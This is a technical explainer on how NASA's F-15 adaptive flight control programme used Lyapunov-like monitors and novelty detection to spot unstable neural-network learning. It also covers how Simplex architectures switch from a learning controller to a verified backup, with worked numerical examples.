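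NASA researchers Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) revisited the accident to resolve questions about the adaptive system's role. In a companion paper, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data as well as simulation. They attribute the accident to interactions between the aircraft's systems and to oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface. If they are right, a stability proof for the control law would have addressed only part of what went wrong.

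## How did Lyapunov monitors detect unstable learning in NASA's F-15 programme?

A learning law derived from a Lyapunov function comes with a stability proof. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System for the F-15 took its learning rules from research on data clustering, so it had no such proof. A group at West Virginia University proved that the network's learning converges when the data do not change. For changing data, they computed Lyapunov-like functions while the network was learning. These scalars should fall towards zero if learning converges, although no full proof shows that they must. The group treated a sudden rise in them as a warning.

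### The network's place in the control system

*Integration of Online Parameter Identification and Neural Network for In-Flight Adaptive Control* (Hageman, Smith and Stachowiak, 2003) describes a controller that contained a model of the aircraft made up of 26 stability and control derivatives. One of these gives the change in pitching moment, which turns the nose up or down, for a change in the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The controller used the model to decide how far to move each control surface, so an error in a derivative produced an error in the command.

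The system's pretrained network calculated all 26 derivatives from the flight condition and surface positions. It had learned from wind-tunnel data for an earlier engine-nozzle shape, and Hageman and colleagues suspect that this made its pitch estimates less accurate.

To correct such errors, a parameter identification program compared the aircraft's motion with the movements of its control surfaces over the last ten seconds. It estimated only 13 derivatives and took the other 13 from the pretrained network, because several surfaces move together and their separate effects are hard to tell apart. The program accepted an estimate only if the calculated errors were small and had stayed small for a set number of frames, and if the aircraft had moved enough to supply useful information. Åström similarly advises against fitting a model to bad data. In a simulated deceleration without deliberate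 stick movements, the estimates became erratic and failed the tests.

The identification process kept no data older than ten seconds, so the online network stored a correction for each flight condition. The controller added this correction to the pretrained value, even when no valid new estimate was available. NASA's engineers found that a single network for all the corrections took too long to train and let the axes of motion interfere with each other. They settled on five networks: one for each of the three turning moments, one for the side force and one for the normal force.

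Hageman and colleagues tested the complete learning loop in a piloted simulation. They altered the pitching-moment derivative after 5 seconds, and the pitch rate stopped following the pilot's command closely with only the pretrained network running. They switched learning on at 10 seconds, and the pilot made one set of pitch, roll and yaw movements to excite the system. After 20 seconds the pilot repeated the pitch movement, and the aircraft followed the command very closely. Learning had corrected both the alteration and the pretrained network's own error.

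*Direct Adaptive Aircraft Control Using Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (Jorgensen, 1997) had earlier combined this type of network with a direct adaptive controller for the F-15 and tested the combination in simulations that included a locked stabilator and air turbulence. A direct controller uses feedback to add corrections to the commands. The system of Hageman and colleagues was indirect, because it changed the controller's model, which the controller then used to recalculate the commands. Its learning rules fitted the network to the identified derivatives, whereas the Lyapunov-derived laws used the aircraft's tracking error.

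### How the network learned

The online networks were Dynamic Cell Structures (DCS). Bruske and Sommer, in *Dynamic Cell Structures*, define a DCS as a set of nodes with edges between some of them. Each node has a position in the space of inputs, such as Mach number and angle of attack, and an output, which in the F-15 was a set of derivative corrections.

Suppose Mach number is the only input and nodes A, B and C lie at 0.80, 0.90 and 1.10. Edges of weight 1 connect A to B and B to C. When a valid correction arrives for Mach 0.94, the network learns from it as follows.

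1. It finds the two nearest nodes. B is the best-matching node, at a distance of 0.04, and A is second, at 0.14.
2. It updates the edges by a competitive Hebbian rule, which links nodes that respond to the same data. The weight of the edge A–B becomes max(y_A·y_B, old weight), where y is a node's activation and increases as the data point gets closer. Every other edge weight shrinks by a forgetting factor, and the network deletes edges whose weight has fallen below a threshold. With a factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.1, an edge of weight 1 falls below the threshold after 22 updates without renewal.
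3. It moves nodes towards the data point p by a rule based on Kohonen's. The best-matching node moves by η_b(p − w_b) and each of its neighbours by η_n(p − w_j), where w is a node's position. If η_b = 0.1 and η_n = 0.01, B moves to 0.904, A to 0.8014 and C to 1.0984.
4. It adjusts the outputs of B and its neighbours towards the new correction, and adds the squared output error to a running total for B.
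5. After a set number of data points, it inserts a node between the node with the largest total and that node's neighbour with the largest total. The new node gets an edge to each of them, and the old edge between them disappears.

*DCS-Neural-Network Program for Aircraft Control and Testing* notes that NASA's program also inserted nodes according to accumulated error. This puts more nodes where the network performs worst. For the F-15, that included the region near the speed of sound, where the derivatives change quickly. In one simulated acceleration and deceleration, Hageman and colleagues' network ended with 19 nodes and 68 edges.

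To recall a correction, the network takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the best-matching node and its neighbours, so the edges between nodes affect what the controller receives. An edge between a node at Mach 0.85 and one at Mach 1.15 would mix subsonic and supersonic corrections. Ideally, edges connect only nodes that represent adjacent parts of the data, a property called topology preservation. Yerramalla (2005), in *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks*, considers this property important for stable adaptation and proposes a modified DCS algorithm that preserves topology more robustly.

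### A proof for data that do not change

In 2003 the West Virginia group published a proof that a DCS network is globally asymptotically stable while it learns from a fixed input manifold, that is, an unchanging set from which the training data come. Yerramalla, Cukic and Fuller (2003), in *Lyapunov Stability Analysis of the Quantization Error for DCS Neural Networks*, applied Lyapunov analysis to the error that remains when nodes stand in for data points. For n data points, Bruske and Sommer define this quantisation error as

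E = (1/n) Σ‖p_i − w_b(i)‖²,

where w_b(i) is the position of the node nearest to p_i. In one of their tests, E fell to 3% of its initial value as the network grew from 3 nodes to 33.

It is easy to see why E behaves much like a Lyapunov function when the data are fixed. Take a node at w that is the nearest node for m points with mean c. Its share of the total squared error is

Σ‖p_i − c‖² + m‖w − c‖².

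If the node moves a fraction η of the way towards c, the second term shrinks to (1 − η)² of its previous value and the first stays the same. Some points may now be closer to another node, and assigning them to that node lowers E further. Adding a node cannot increase E either, because it can only shorten the distance from a point to its nearest node.

This sketch leaves out two features of the real algorithm. Neighbouring nodes also move, which can raise the error for the points they represent, and each update uses one point rather than the mean. For example, if the data are 0 and 1 and the only node is at 0.5, then E = 0.25. Presenting the point 1 with η = 0.1 moves the node to 0.55 and raises E to 0.2525. A complete proof has to account for such steps, for instance by showing that E falls on average or by making the steps smaller over time.

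For a network of limited size, it is safer to take the global stability result to mean that learning settles, not that it always reaches the same weights or a perfect fit. Liu and colleagues define global asymptotic stability as V tending to zero over the entire state space. If V is the quantisation error, it can reach zero only when every distinct data point has its own node. The F-15 network grew only up to a certain number of nodes, according to Mladenovski (2004), in *Information fusion schemes for real time risk assessment in adaptive control systems*. With two nodes and data at 0, 1 and 2, the lowest possible error is E = 1/6, which occurs with nodes at either 0 and 1.5 or 0.5 and 2. The nodes may settle in either arrangement, depending on where they start.

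Yerramalla applied the approach to DCS, Sigma-Pi and Adaline networks, but limited it to stationary data. Flight data are not stationary, because an aircraft changes speed and altitude, and damage can alter its derivatives within a single frame. Suppose that one node sits on a data point at 0, so that E = 0. If the data jump to 1, E jumps to 1, whatever the learning rule. The condition that V never increases then fails, even though the network's learning is not at fault. This happens because E is defined in terms of the data, so changing the data changes the function.

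### Four distances as monitors

The group therefore used a runtime monitor for changing data, which is a program that checks whether measured quantities stay within acceptable limits while a system runs. The monitor checks whether V is decreasing now, whereas a proof would show in advance that V always decreases. The group turned the monitor on when the network began adapting to new data. Liu and colleagues suggest leaving it off in flight conditions that a proof already covers, to save computing time.

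Mladenovski defines four monitors, all of them Euclidean distances between the current data and the network's nodes. For a single data point p they are

- V₁ = ‖p − w_b‖, the distance to the best-matching node;
- V₂ = ‖p − w_s‖, the distance to the second-best node;
- V₃ = the mean distance to the neighbours of the best-matching node;
- V₄ = the mean distance to the other connected nodes.

V₁ depends mainly on how well the Kohonen rule has positioned the nodes. V₃ and V₄ also depend on the edges, and therefore on the Hebbian rule. Liu and colleagues found that the four functions differed in how strongly they reacted to different faults, and chose them to complement each other.

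Only V₁ is certain to be zero when a node represents the data perfectly. In the earlier example, with nodes at Mach 0.80, 0.90, 1.10 and 1.20 and an edge between each consecutive pair, a data point exactly at 0.90 gives V₁ = 0, but V₂ = 0.10, V₃ = 0.15 and V₄ = 0.30. If a network covers a wide range of flight conditions, V₄ will stay high however well the network has learned. All four values can approach zero together only if the nodes lie close to one another, as they might after a few seconds of steady flight. A fixed alarm level for V₄ would therefore have to allow for the spread of the nodes.

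The distances also depend on how the engineers scale each variable, because a change of 0.1 in Mach number and a change of 1,000 feet in altitude have no natural common unit. Hageman and colleagues usually gave Mach number the greatest weight, then angle of attack, and kept the scaling in a configuration file that engineers could edit between flights. If a monitor measures distance in the scaled variables, editing the scaling changes the height of its spikes, so an alarm level that worked before might not work afterwards.

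### Two simulated faults

Liu and colleagues tested the monitors on data from the F-15 simulator. Each run lasted 200 frames at 20 frames per second. Each frame contained four sensor readings and three derivative errors, which are the differences between identified and pretrained values. The data went to one of the five DCS networks. At frame 100, the simulator either locked the left stabilator at +3 degrees or removed half the surface of the right aileron, a hinged panel on the wing that rolls the aircraft.

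The monitors showed no prominent spikes before the stabilator fault. All four spiked at frame 100 in both runs. They approached zero within about 50 frames, or 2.5 seconds, after the stabilator locked, but took longer after the loss of half the aileron, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the more severe damage.

While the values are high, the network does not yet represent the new data well, so Liu and colleagues advise placing little confidence in its output. They take the later decay as evidence that the network has accommodated the fault. They leave it to an engineer to decide whether the recovery is fast enough to be safe, which depends on the aircraft. For example, a deviation that doubles every second without the right correction grows almost sixfold in 2.5 seconds.

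Yerramalla developed a method to predict the recovery time. Given the size of a disturbance, it predicts how many learning cycles the network needs to return to a stable state. A single node shows the idea. If the data jump by a distance J and then stay put, the node's distance from the data after k cycles is J(1 − η)^k. It falls below a tolerance h after

k = ln(J/h) / ln(1/(1 − η))

cycles, rounded up. With η = 0.06, J = 1 and h = 0.05, this takes 49 cycles, close to the 50 frames in the stabilator run. A jump twice as large takes 60. The recovery time grows only with the logarithm of the jump, so in this model a much slower recovery would suggest that the data were still moving.

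If the data move by δ in every frame, the distance settles at δ/η instead of going to zero. This is an ultimate bound, with the motion of the data as the disturbance. A steady acceleration can therefore keep a monitor above zero even when learning is working properly. The same formula also means that gradual damage is harder to detect. A change of 1 in a single frame produces a spike of 1, but the same change spread evenly over ten seconds produces a peak of only about 0.08. Ice building up on a wing might never cause a spike, even if it eventually altered the aerodynamics as much as a broken surface.

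Parameter identification can smooth an abrupt fault in a similar way. Five seconds after the damage, half of a ten-second window is still data from the healthy aircraft. With Hageman and colleagues' settings, a run that ends five seconds after the fault would be too short to show the full recovery. The validity tests might also reject the estimates while they are changing. The network would then not train on them at first, and a monitor of its learning would react late.

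### Detecting unfamiliar data

Liu and colleagues combined the stability monitors with a novelty detector, which checks whether the data resemble those from normal flight. The detector uses a method called support vector data description, which finds the smallest sphere that contains all the normal data. The sphere's centre is a weighted average of the data points, a = Σα_i x_i, with non-negative weights α_i that add up to 1. Most of the weights are zero. The points with non-zero weights lie on the surface of the sphere and determine its radius R.

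Flight data rarely fill a sphere, so the method measures similarity with a Gaussian function,

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²),

where s sets the distance over which similarity fades. This is equivalent to drawing the sphere in another space, and its boundary in the original space can follow the shape of the data. The detector accepts a new point z as normal if

1 − 2Σα_i K(z, x_i) + ΣΣα_i α_j K(x_i, x_j) ≤ R².

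If the normal data are just the points 0 and 1 and s = 1, then R² is about 0.32. The left-hand side is 0.13 for z = 0.5, which passes, and 1.30 for z = 2, which fails. At z = 5 it is 1.68, almost its maximum. The score can therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar data, but it is of little use for comparing two points that are both very far from normal.

Training the detector requires no examples of faults, which is an advantage because nobody can list every way an aircraft might break. Liu and colleagues trained it on 800 points from 40 seconds of normal simulated flight. In both fault runs, its novelty measure was highest after frame 100. The data after the aileron loss lay further outside the boundary than the data after the stabilator fault.

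But forty seconds of flight cover few speeds, altitudes or manoeuvres, so a healthy aircraft in a condition outside the training data can look as novel as a damaged one. Liu and colleagues note that the alarm threshold needs sufficient testing in each domain where engineers use the detector.

Filtering also conflicts with learning. Liu and colleagues intended the detector to help decide which data may enter the network. Blocking all unfamiliar data would protect the network from bad sensor readings, but would also withhold the data it needs to adapt to damage. A later paper by Liu, Cukic, Fuller and colleagues (2006), *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, addresses this by distinguishing transients from failures by how long the novelty lasts and how large it is. The detector filters out the transients and lets failure data through. However, waiting to see whether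 a disturbance lasts delays adaptation. At 20 frames per second, a half-second wait withholds the first 10 frames of a failure.

### Combining the monitors

A pilot or engineer cannot easily watch four fluctuating graphs, so Mladenovski developed two ways to combine them into a measure of confidence. One is based on Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns degrees of belief to propositions and combines the evidence for them. For each monitor, Mladenovski divides the current value by the largest value so far. The result, x, is the degree of belief that the network represents the data badly, and 1 − x is the degree of belief that it represents them well.

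Dempster's original rule assumes independent sources of evidence. The four monitors all measure the same network, so they are not independent. Mladenovski instead used a rule that the roboticist Robin Murphy had proposed for dependent evidence. For beliefs x and y it gives

m(x, y) = (xy)^n / {(xy)^n + [(1 − x)(1 − y)]^n}.

With n = 1, this is Dempster's rule. Mladenovski chose the neutral value n = 0.5 because the degree of dependence between the monitors was not well understood.

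The effect of n is clearer in terms of odds, x/(1 − x). Dempster's rule multiplies the odds, so four monitors that each indicate 0.9 produce a combined belief of 0.9998. With n = 0.5, Murphy's rule takes the square root of the product, and the combined belief stays at 0.9. The lower value is sensible if the monitors largely provide the same information.

The result of Murphy's rule depends on the order in which the monitors are combined. With n = 0.5, the first two of the four monitors get a weight of 1/8 each, the third gets 1/4 and the last gets 1/2. Mladenovski proved that sorting the values in increasing order gives the greatest belief in an error, and decreasing order the smallest. The method reports both extremes as a range of confidence. If one monitor reads 0.9 and the other three read 0.1, confidence that there is no error lies between 0.50 and 0.84. Dempster's rule would give 0.99,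 so the three low readings would mask the high one.

The second method uses fuzzy logic to classify each monitor's value as good, normal or bad, with gradual transitions between these classes. It then applies a rule for each of the 81 possible combinations to produce a single confidence level, which a display could show as a traffic light.

Mladenovski tested both methods on nine simulated runs. The network trained for 200 frames in each, and in seven of them a fault occurred halfway through.

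| Condition | Response of the monitors | Confidence by Murphy's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Left stabilator locked at 0° | spikes, highest in V₁ and V₄ | falls, and the range widens |
| Left stabilator locked at +3° | significant spikes in all four | falls sharply, recovers after about 60 frames |
| Left stabilator locked at −3° | mainly V₁ and V₄ | falls to around 0.7 |
| Right aileron locked at +3° | mainly V₁ | 0.7 to 0.9 |
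| Right aileron locked at −3° | weak | 0.8 to 0.9, recovers after about 10 frames |
| Half of left stabilator lost | very high in V₁ and V₄, significant in V₂ and V₃ | falls below 0.4, low for about 60 frames |
| Half of right aileron lost | at most 0.2 | small, brief fall |
| No fault (two runs) | very low | stays high |

The fuzzy method produced a broadly similar pattern, but when the right aileron locked at +3 degrees, its confidence fell only slightly, even though V₁ had clearly reacted. This case supports using several monitors, but also shows that the method of combining them can weaken a warning.

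When half of the right aileron was lost, Mladenovski found only a weak response and a quick recovery, but Liu and colleagues reported strong spikes and a slower recovery than after the stabilator fault. Normalisation may account for part of the difference. A DCS network usually represents the data poorly when it starts learning, so the largest value so far may come from the first few frames. The larger that value, the smaller a later spike appears after normalisation. The two studies may also have differed in flight condition or in the derivatives that the network was learning. Whatever the reason, the size of a spike is an unreliable guide to the severity of a fault.

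Dividing by the running maximum also makes every restart of the network look like the worst possible error, because in the first frame each monitor is divided by itself and equals 1. An alarm based on these values would need to ignore a start-up period, during which it could not detect a real fault.

### What a spike can mean

All four monitors measure how close the network's nodes are to its data. They contain neither the aircraft's deviation from its intended path nor the commands that the controller sends. A small example shows how far this can be from stability. Let the plant be

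x(k+1) = ax(k) + u(k),

and let the controller apply u = −(â − 0.5)x, where â is the value of a that the network has stored. The closed loop multiplies the deviation by a − â + 0.5 at each step. If a = 1.2 and the network has learned this correctly, the factor is 0.5.

If damage raises a to 1.8 and the identification program immediately finds the new value, the monitor V₁ jumps to 0.6, the gap between the data and the stored value. Until the network adapts, the loop's factor is 1.1 and the deviation grows. If damage instead lowers a to 0.6, V₁ also jumps to 0.6, but the factor is −0.1 and the deviation almost vanishes in one step. The size of the jump therefore doesn't show whether the deviation will grow.

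A low monitor value can be equally misleading, because it shows only that the network has learned the identification program's estimates, not that they are correct. If the program reports a = 0.5 while the true value is still 1.2, the network may learn the wrong value perfectly. V₁ then falls to zero, but the controller sends no correction and the deviation grows by 20% at each step. Hageman and colleagues point out that such errors may arise because the program takes 13 derivatives from the pretrained network. If those are wrong, the other 13 estimates change to compensate.

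A spike may even be a sign that adaptation is starting as it should, because sudden damage makes the old corrections out of date and the network has to change. If learning succeeds, the monitor values fall again, but this takes time to observe. A network that can no longer move its nodes would produce the same initial spike as a healthy one, followed by a plateau.

In both of Liu and colleagues' published fault runs, the monitor readings responded to a sudden change and then fell as the network adapted. These runs are evidence that the monitors can reveal a fault and track the recovery, but they do not test whether the monitors can detect learning that never recovers. *Stability monitoring and analysis of learning in adaptive systems* (Yerramalla, Cukic and colleagues, 2006) comes closer to this test. It reports that monitors detected divergent learning in experiments with data from an adaptive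 flight control system. This supports the claim that the monitors can detect unstable learning, but does not show whether the aircraft would be stable.

### Error rates and the authors' replies

A useful monitor must detect most dangerous events without raising too many false alarms. Two detections in two runs are weak evidence that a monitor can do this. Even if the two faults had been randomly sampled from all relevant faults, a monitor that catches only 22% of such faults would catch both 5% of the time. The researchers instead chose both faults, and each appeared in full in a single frame.

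Mladenovski tested more faults but set no alarm threshold, so false alarms and missed detections cannot be counted. An alarm triggered when confidence fell to 0.75 would miss the right aileron locked at −3 degrees, because confidence in that run fell only to about 0.8. A higher threshold would catch this fault but could cause more false alarms in turbulence or hard manoeuvres. The two runs without a fault total only 20 seconds. If no alarm occurred in that time, the data would still be compatible at the 95% level with up to about 540 false alarms an hour, assuming that false alarms occur independently at a constant rate.

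Yerramalla used ROC curves to present the trade-off between the monitoring system's sensitivity and selectivity. An ROC curve plots the share of real events that a detector catches against its false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. This is the right kind of evidence, but a curve applies only to the mix of faults and normal flight used to produce it. If the tests contained mainly abrupt faults, for instance, the measured detection rate would not apply to slow damage. The curve also does not determine which threshold to use, because that depends on how harmful a missed fault is compared with a false alarm.

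The group did not present the monitors as a complete proof of safety. Yerramalla calls the stability of online adaptation a "heuristic measure of correctness", so a stable learner can still be wrong. Fuller, Yerramalla and Cukic (2006), in *Stability properties of neural networks*, suggest combining Lyapunov analysis with probabilistic methods to achieve high reliability. Liu and colleagues' framework also has a separate safety monitor that keeps unsafe adjustments out of the controller.

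The strongest qualification is that the stability monitors suit only one of the two modes of learning described in *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*. In Type I learning, the network receives one new data point every control cycle, and the monitors are designed for the rapid changes that follow. In Type II learning, the network trains on a buffer of stored data, and the monitors would not be effective, according to the paper. It proposes a validity index for this mode, which attaches a measure of confidence to each of the network's outputs. The version of the F-15 software that Hageman and colleagues describe selected data to add to a training set, which resembles Type II more than Type I. If it did learn from a buffer, the results of the frame-by-frame experiments might not apply to it.

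## What should the system do when a monitor raises an alarm?

An alarm helps only if some available action can still bring the plant back. In the scalar loop, where the next state is 1.2x + u and the actuator limits u to ±1, a controller can still recover if the alarm comes at x = 4, but no controller can if it comes at x = 5.5.

Some plants offer even fewer options. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) simulated an artificial pancreas whose strongest safety measure is to switch off the insulin pump. Switching it off cannot remove insulin already in the body, so the system has to reject a dangerous dose before delivering it.

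### Freezing the weights and rejecting updates

The simplest response is to stop learning and keep the current weights. In the earlier example, the network had correctly stored a plant's growth factor of 1.2. If the identification program starts to report a false value of 0.5, freezing the weights is right because the stored value is still correct. It is wrong if damage has raised the true factor to 1.8, because the stored correction is then too weak. The Lyapunov-like monitors of the F-15 programme would spike in both cases, so the system needs more information than a spike to choose its response.

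Freezing the weight can also come too late. In the earlier example of weight drift, a loop with a delay of 0.2 seconds becomes unstable once the weight passes about 6.7. Freezing the weight at 7 would leave the loop unstable, so the system would have to restore an older weight from memory.

Another option is to test each new set of weights and keep the old set if the new one fails. *A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Dynamic Physical Systems* (Verma, 2020) describes a method that monitors the controllers a learning algorithm proposes and rejects those that lead to instability. Testing each controller separately does not guarantee stability when the system switches between them, as the example of alternating matrices A and B showed. It is sufficient to check that the same function V decreases under every accepted controller, because V then keeps decreasing whichever controller is active.

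A system can also reject a single command from the network, but the actuator still needs some command, and zero is not safe for an unstable plant. The system therefore needs a second controller to supply a replacement known to be safe.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025), its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the plant was running. It combines an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, a simple backup controller verified by proof, and a decision module that chooses between them. The proof covers only the backup and the decision module, so the advanced controller can be a neural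 network of any size and can keep learning.

The engineer starts with the backup controller and finds a Lyapunov function V that decreases under its control wherever V(x) ≤ c. The level c must be small enough for this whole set to lie within the physical limits, such as track length or the largest safe angle, and the actuator must be able to deliver the backup's commands everywhere in the set. A larger set lets the network operate in more states, so Seto and Sha worked out in 1999 how to compute the largest ellipsoid that meets these conditions.

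Let f(x, u) be the next state. At every step, the decision module applies the network's command u only if

V(f(x, u)) ≤ c,

and otherwise applies the backup's command. If the state starts in the set, it can never leave. An accepted command leads to a state in the set by the test, and the backup's command does so because V decreases.

The test requires a prediction. Phan and colleagues list a cheaper alternative, which is to shrink the set by the largest possible motion in one step. For a quadratic V, √V behaves like a distance. If no permitted command can move the state further than m in this distance, then

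√V(next state) ≤ √V(x) + m,

so the network can safely keep control while √V(x) ≤ √c − m.

In the scalar loop with V = x² and c = 16, the set is |x| ≤ 4. The state moves by 0.2x + u at each step, which is at most 0.8 + 1 = 1.8 in magnitude, so the network may act while |x| ≤ 4 − 1.8 = 2.2. Using the actual position instead of the worst one changes the condition to 1.2|x| + 1 ≤ 4, or |x| ≤ 2.5. Using the actual command as well lets the network act in more states. At x = 3, for example, a command of −1 passes because it leads to 2.6, while a command of 0.5 fails because it leads to 4.1.

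Implementations sometimes leave this margin out. Nesti and colleagues tested a neural controller on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole that balances on the end of a rotating arm. Their monitor switches to the backup when V reaches its value at the edge of the estimated region of attraction. They acknowledge that a guarantee needs a prediction one step ahead, but they left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the estimated region was much smaller than the true one. The pole never became unrecoverable in their experiments. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for a laboratory pendulum, but it replaces the proof with an untested assumption about the size of that difference.

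### Delay and model error

If the alarm takes time to arrive, the network may send bad commands for several steps before the backup acts. After n steps of the worst command, the state in the scalar loop can reach

1.2ⁿ|x| + (1 + e)(1.2ⁿ − 1)/0.2,

where e is the largest error in the model's prediction for one step. This must not exceed 4.

| Steps before the backup acts | Largest safe \|x\|, exact model | Largest safe \|x\|, e = 0.2 |
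|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.21 | none |
| 4 | none | none |

With four steps of delay, even a state exactly on target is unsafe. Model error also weakens the backup. At |x| = 4, the backup's full command reduces |x| only to 3.8 in the next step, so an error of more than 0.2 can push the state out of the set while the backup is in control. With e = 0.3, the designer must start from a smaller set, |x| ≤ 3.5.

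*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) measured how much margin a real machine needs. The test used a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 metre of a path, with a controller that acted every 0.05 seconds. The researchers reversed the controller's steering command to imitate a failure. In 4,000 runs simulated with the proof's equations, predicting one step ahead kept the deviation below 0.99 metres. In a more realistic simulator with wheel slip, the robot strayed by 1.8 to 3.3 metres under the same rule. On the physical robot, the deviation reached 11.4 metres.

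Looking further ahead made the system switch earlier and restored safety. With a horizon of 10 steps, the physical robot still broke the limit three times when the system could change between two backups during a recovery. With 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, it stayed within 0.7 metres in every configuration. The longer horizon compensates for slip and actuator lag that the model omits, but Jäger and colleagues found the length by trial. The guarantee for the physical robot therefore depends on testing, although the backup's region of attraction comes from a proof.

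A neural network trained on recorded human driving then steered the robot around an urban test track, with a horizon of 12 steps. In three runs, the largest deviation was 0.41 metres. Apart from activations at the start and end of the track, the backup intervened about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds. No run had a violation, but with only three runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 63% per run.

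### Needless switching and chattering

Every safety margin also makes the backup take over in situations that the network would have handled. On a second machine, a rover driving along a corridor about 2 metres wide, Nesti and colleagues kept the side safety distances small because larger ones would have caused many false stops. They could accept small distances because the network drove at no more than 1 metre per second.

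Computing the region of attraction more accurately reduces needless switching while keeping the margin. Jäger and colleagues computed separate regions for different path curvatures and used only those relevant to the path ahead. They also gave the system two backup controllers, a slower one that could recover from more states and a faster one that took over when the error had decreased. In the matched simulation, the average deviation at which a backup took over from the network rose from 0.39 metres with the faster backup alone to 0.44 metres with both. The gain is modest, and the physical robot's three violations at 10 steps all occurred when it had both backups.

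The decision module must also determine when to give control back. In early versions of Simplex, the advanced controller stayed off until a person enabled it again. Automatic return can cause chattering, or rapid switching between controllers. If a broken network in the scalar loop always commands +1, the state rises from zero to 1, 2.2 and 3.64. The next step would take it to 5.37, so the backup takes over. If the network regains control as soon as one of its commands passes the test, it controls about one step in every four or five, and the actuator jumps between +1 and −1. The switching rule keeps the state within |x| ≤ 4, but the state won't converge unless the backup stays in control for long enough.

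The usual way to prevent rapid switching between the network and the backup is hysteresis, which sets a stricter condition for returning to the network than for leaving it. On the pendulum, the backup takes over when V reaches 1 and returns control when V falls below 0.1, about a third of the way from the target to the V = 1 boundary. Phan and colleagues instead simulate several steps under the network's control and return control only if no new switch would occur. Neither method corrects the network, so it can make the same mistake after every return.

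### Learning while the backup protects the plant

Phan and colleagues addressed this by retraining the network whenever the backup was in control. The network kept proposing commands, and a simulation predicted each one's effect. Commands that would have led out of the recoverable set were heavily penalized in training but never reached the plant.

In a simulated test, a rover had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The recoverable set was defined by a stopping distance instead of a Lyapunov level set. At the full speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needed 0.2 metres to brake, and with safety margins added, the backup took over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. Control returned to the network at 0.81 metres.

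The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which provided about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then compared the original and retrained networks, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting states. The number of runs that met the switching condition fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Another 3 million samples of ordinary training achieved less. But the obstacles were the same in training and testing, so these figures do not show how the network would perform around different ones. Eight runs also still met the switching condition after retraining, which is a reason to keep the backup.

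Cao, Mao, Sha and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a real four-legged robot in *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine*. The safe set is V ≤ 1, and the backup takes over when V reaches 0.65. It steers the robot towards a point between its current state and the target. According to their theorem, the squared distance to this point is multiplied by at most β at each step, provided that the error in the backup's model stays within a known bound. This bound on the distance is used to set how long the backup must stay in control. With β = 0.8, for example, reducing the squared distance to a tenth takes at most 11 steps. They used 10 steps on the robot.

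The network had trained in simulation at 0.6 metres per second, and the real robot had to walk at 0.35. The safety limits included a height error of 0.12 metres and a heading error of 0.2 radians. The pretrained network broke the limits on the real robot, as did a copy that had kept learning for 20 episodes of 15 seconds without a backup. With the Simplex switch, the robot stayed within the limits in the first episode and in the later ones that the paper reports. When Cao and colleagues turned the backup off in the 20th episode, the robot walked safely under the network alone.

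This is stronger evidence than a simulation, but the threshold of 0.65 needs its own justification. Since √1 − √0.65 is about 0.19, the one-step bound requires that no command move the state by more than 0.19 in the distance √V. The theorem about the backup does not prove this for the network's commands.

The two studies also differ in what the network learns from. Cao and colleagues replace its unsafe commands in the training data with the backup's commands. Phan and colleagues tried a similar replacement on a simulated pendulum, and the resulting networks issued an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained with penalties never did. A network may not learn to avoid its own mistakes if they are missing from its training data. Cao and colleagues started from a trained network, added its output to that of a model-based controller, and used a reward based on V. Any of these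 may have prevented the problem.

### The F-15 safety monitor

On NASA's F-15, the learning software did not run in the flight control computer, so the engineers added a safety monitor between the two. According to Williams's *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, the monitor scaled the stability and control derivatives to values between 0 and 1, combined them in groups into checksums, and compared the checksums with limits stored in a table. It disengaged the experimental system after a single large error, or after a smaller one that persisted for a set number of frames.

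This monitor checked the numbers that the controller was about to use, rather than where the plant was about to go, as a Simplex decision module does. It needed no model of the closed loop and no Lyapunov function, and it could catch a corrupted value before the aircraft responded. But a derivative can be within its limits and still be wrong for the damaged aircraft. A checksum that is a simple sum can miss two opposite errors because they cancel. Waiting for an error to persist also delays the response.

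Stored limits can also reject a correct update. During flights in 2003, the identification program found that the derivative of pitching moment with respect to angle of attack differed from its pretrained value by more than 50%. Simulations with this and three smaller corrections matched the flight data more closely and predicted better handling. Limits tight enough to exclude a 50% change would have blocked the most important correction. The flights did not test how well the monitor protects the aircraft from bad learning, because the online network sent its output to recorders and the ground but not to the controller.

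Disengaging the neural network is safe only if the remaining controller can recover from the current state. The monitor, as Williams describes it, did not check this. The remaining controller can probably recover an undamaged aircraft in steady flight, but may be unable to after the loss of a control surface.

### When the backup fails too

A fault that makes the network fail can also disable the backup. Suppose damage halves the actuator's range in the scalar loop. The backup can then recover only from |x| < 2.5. At x = 3, its full command of −0.5 gives 3.1, and the state diverges, although the decision module still treats states up to 4 as recoverable. A falsified measurement can make the network, the backup and the decision module all act on a wrong state.

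Running the neural network and its backup in separate software environments removes some causes of both failing together. Nesti and colleagues ran the network under Linux in one virtual machine and the pendulum's backup controller, monitor and sensor processing in another. A crash or intrusion on the network's side would leave the backup running. The monitor also switched to the backup if the network's commands stopped arriving on time. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available, so late commands were a real possibility. But both virtual machines ran on the same chip, so a power or hardware failure could stop both.

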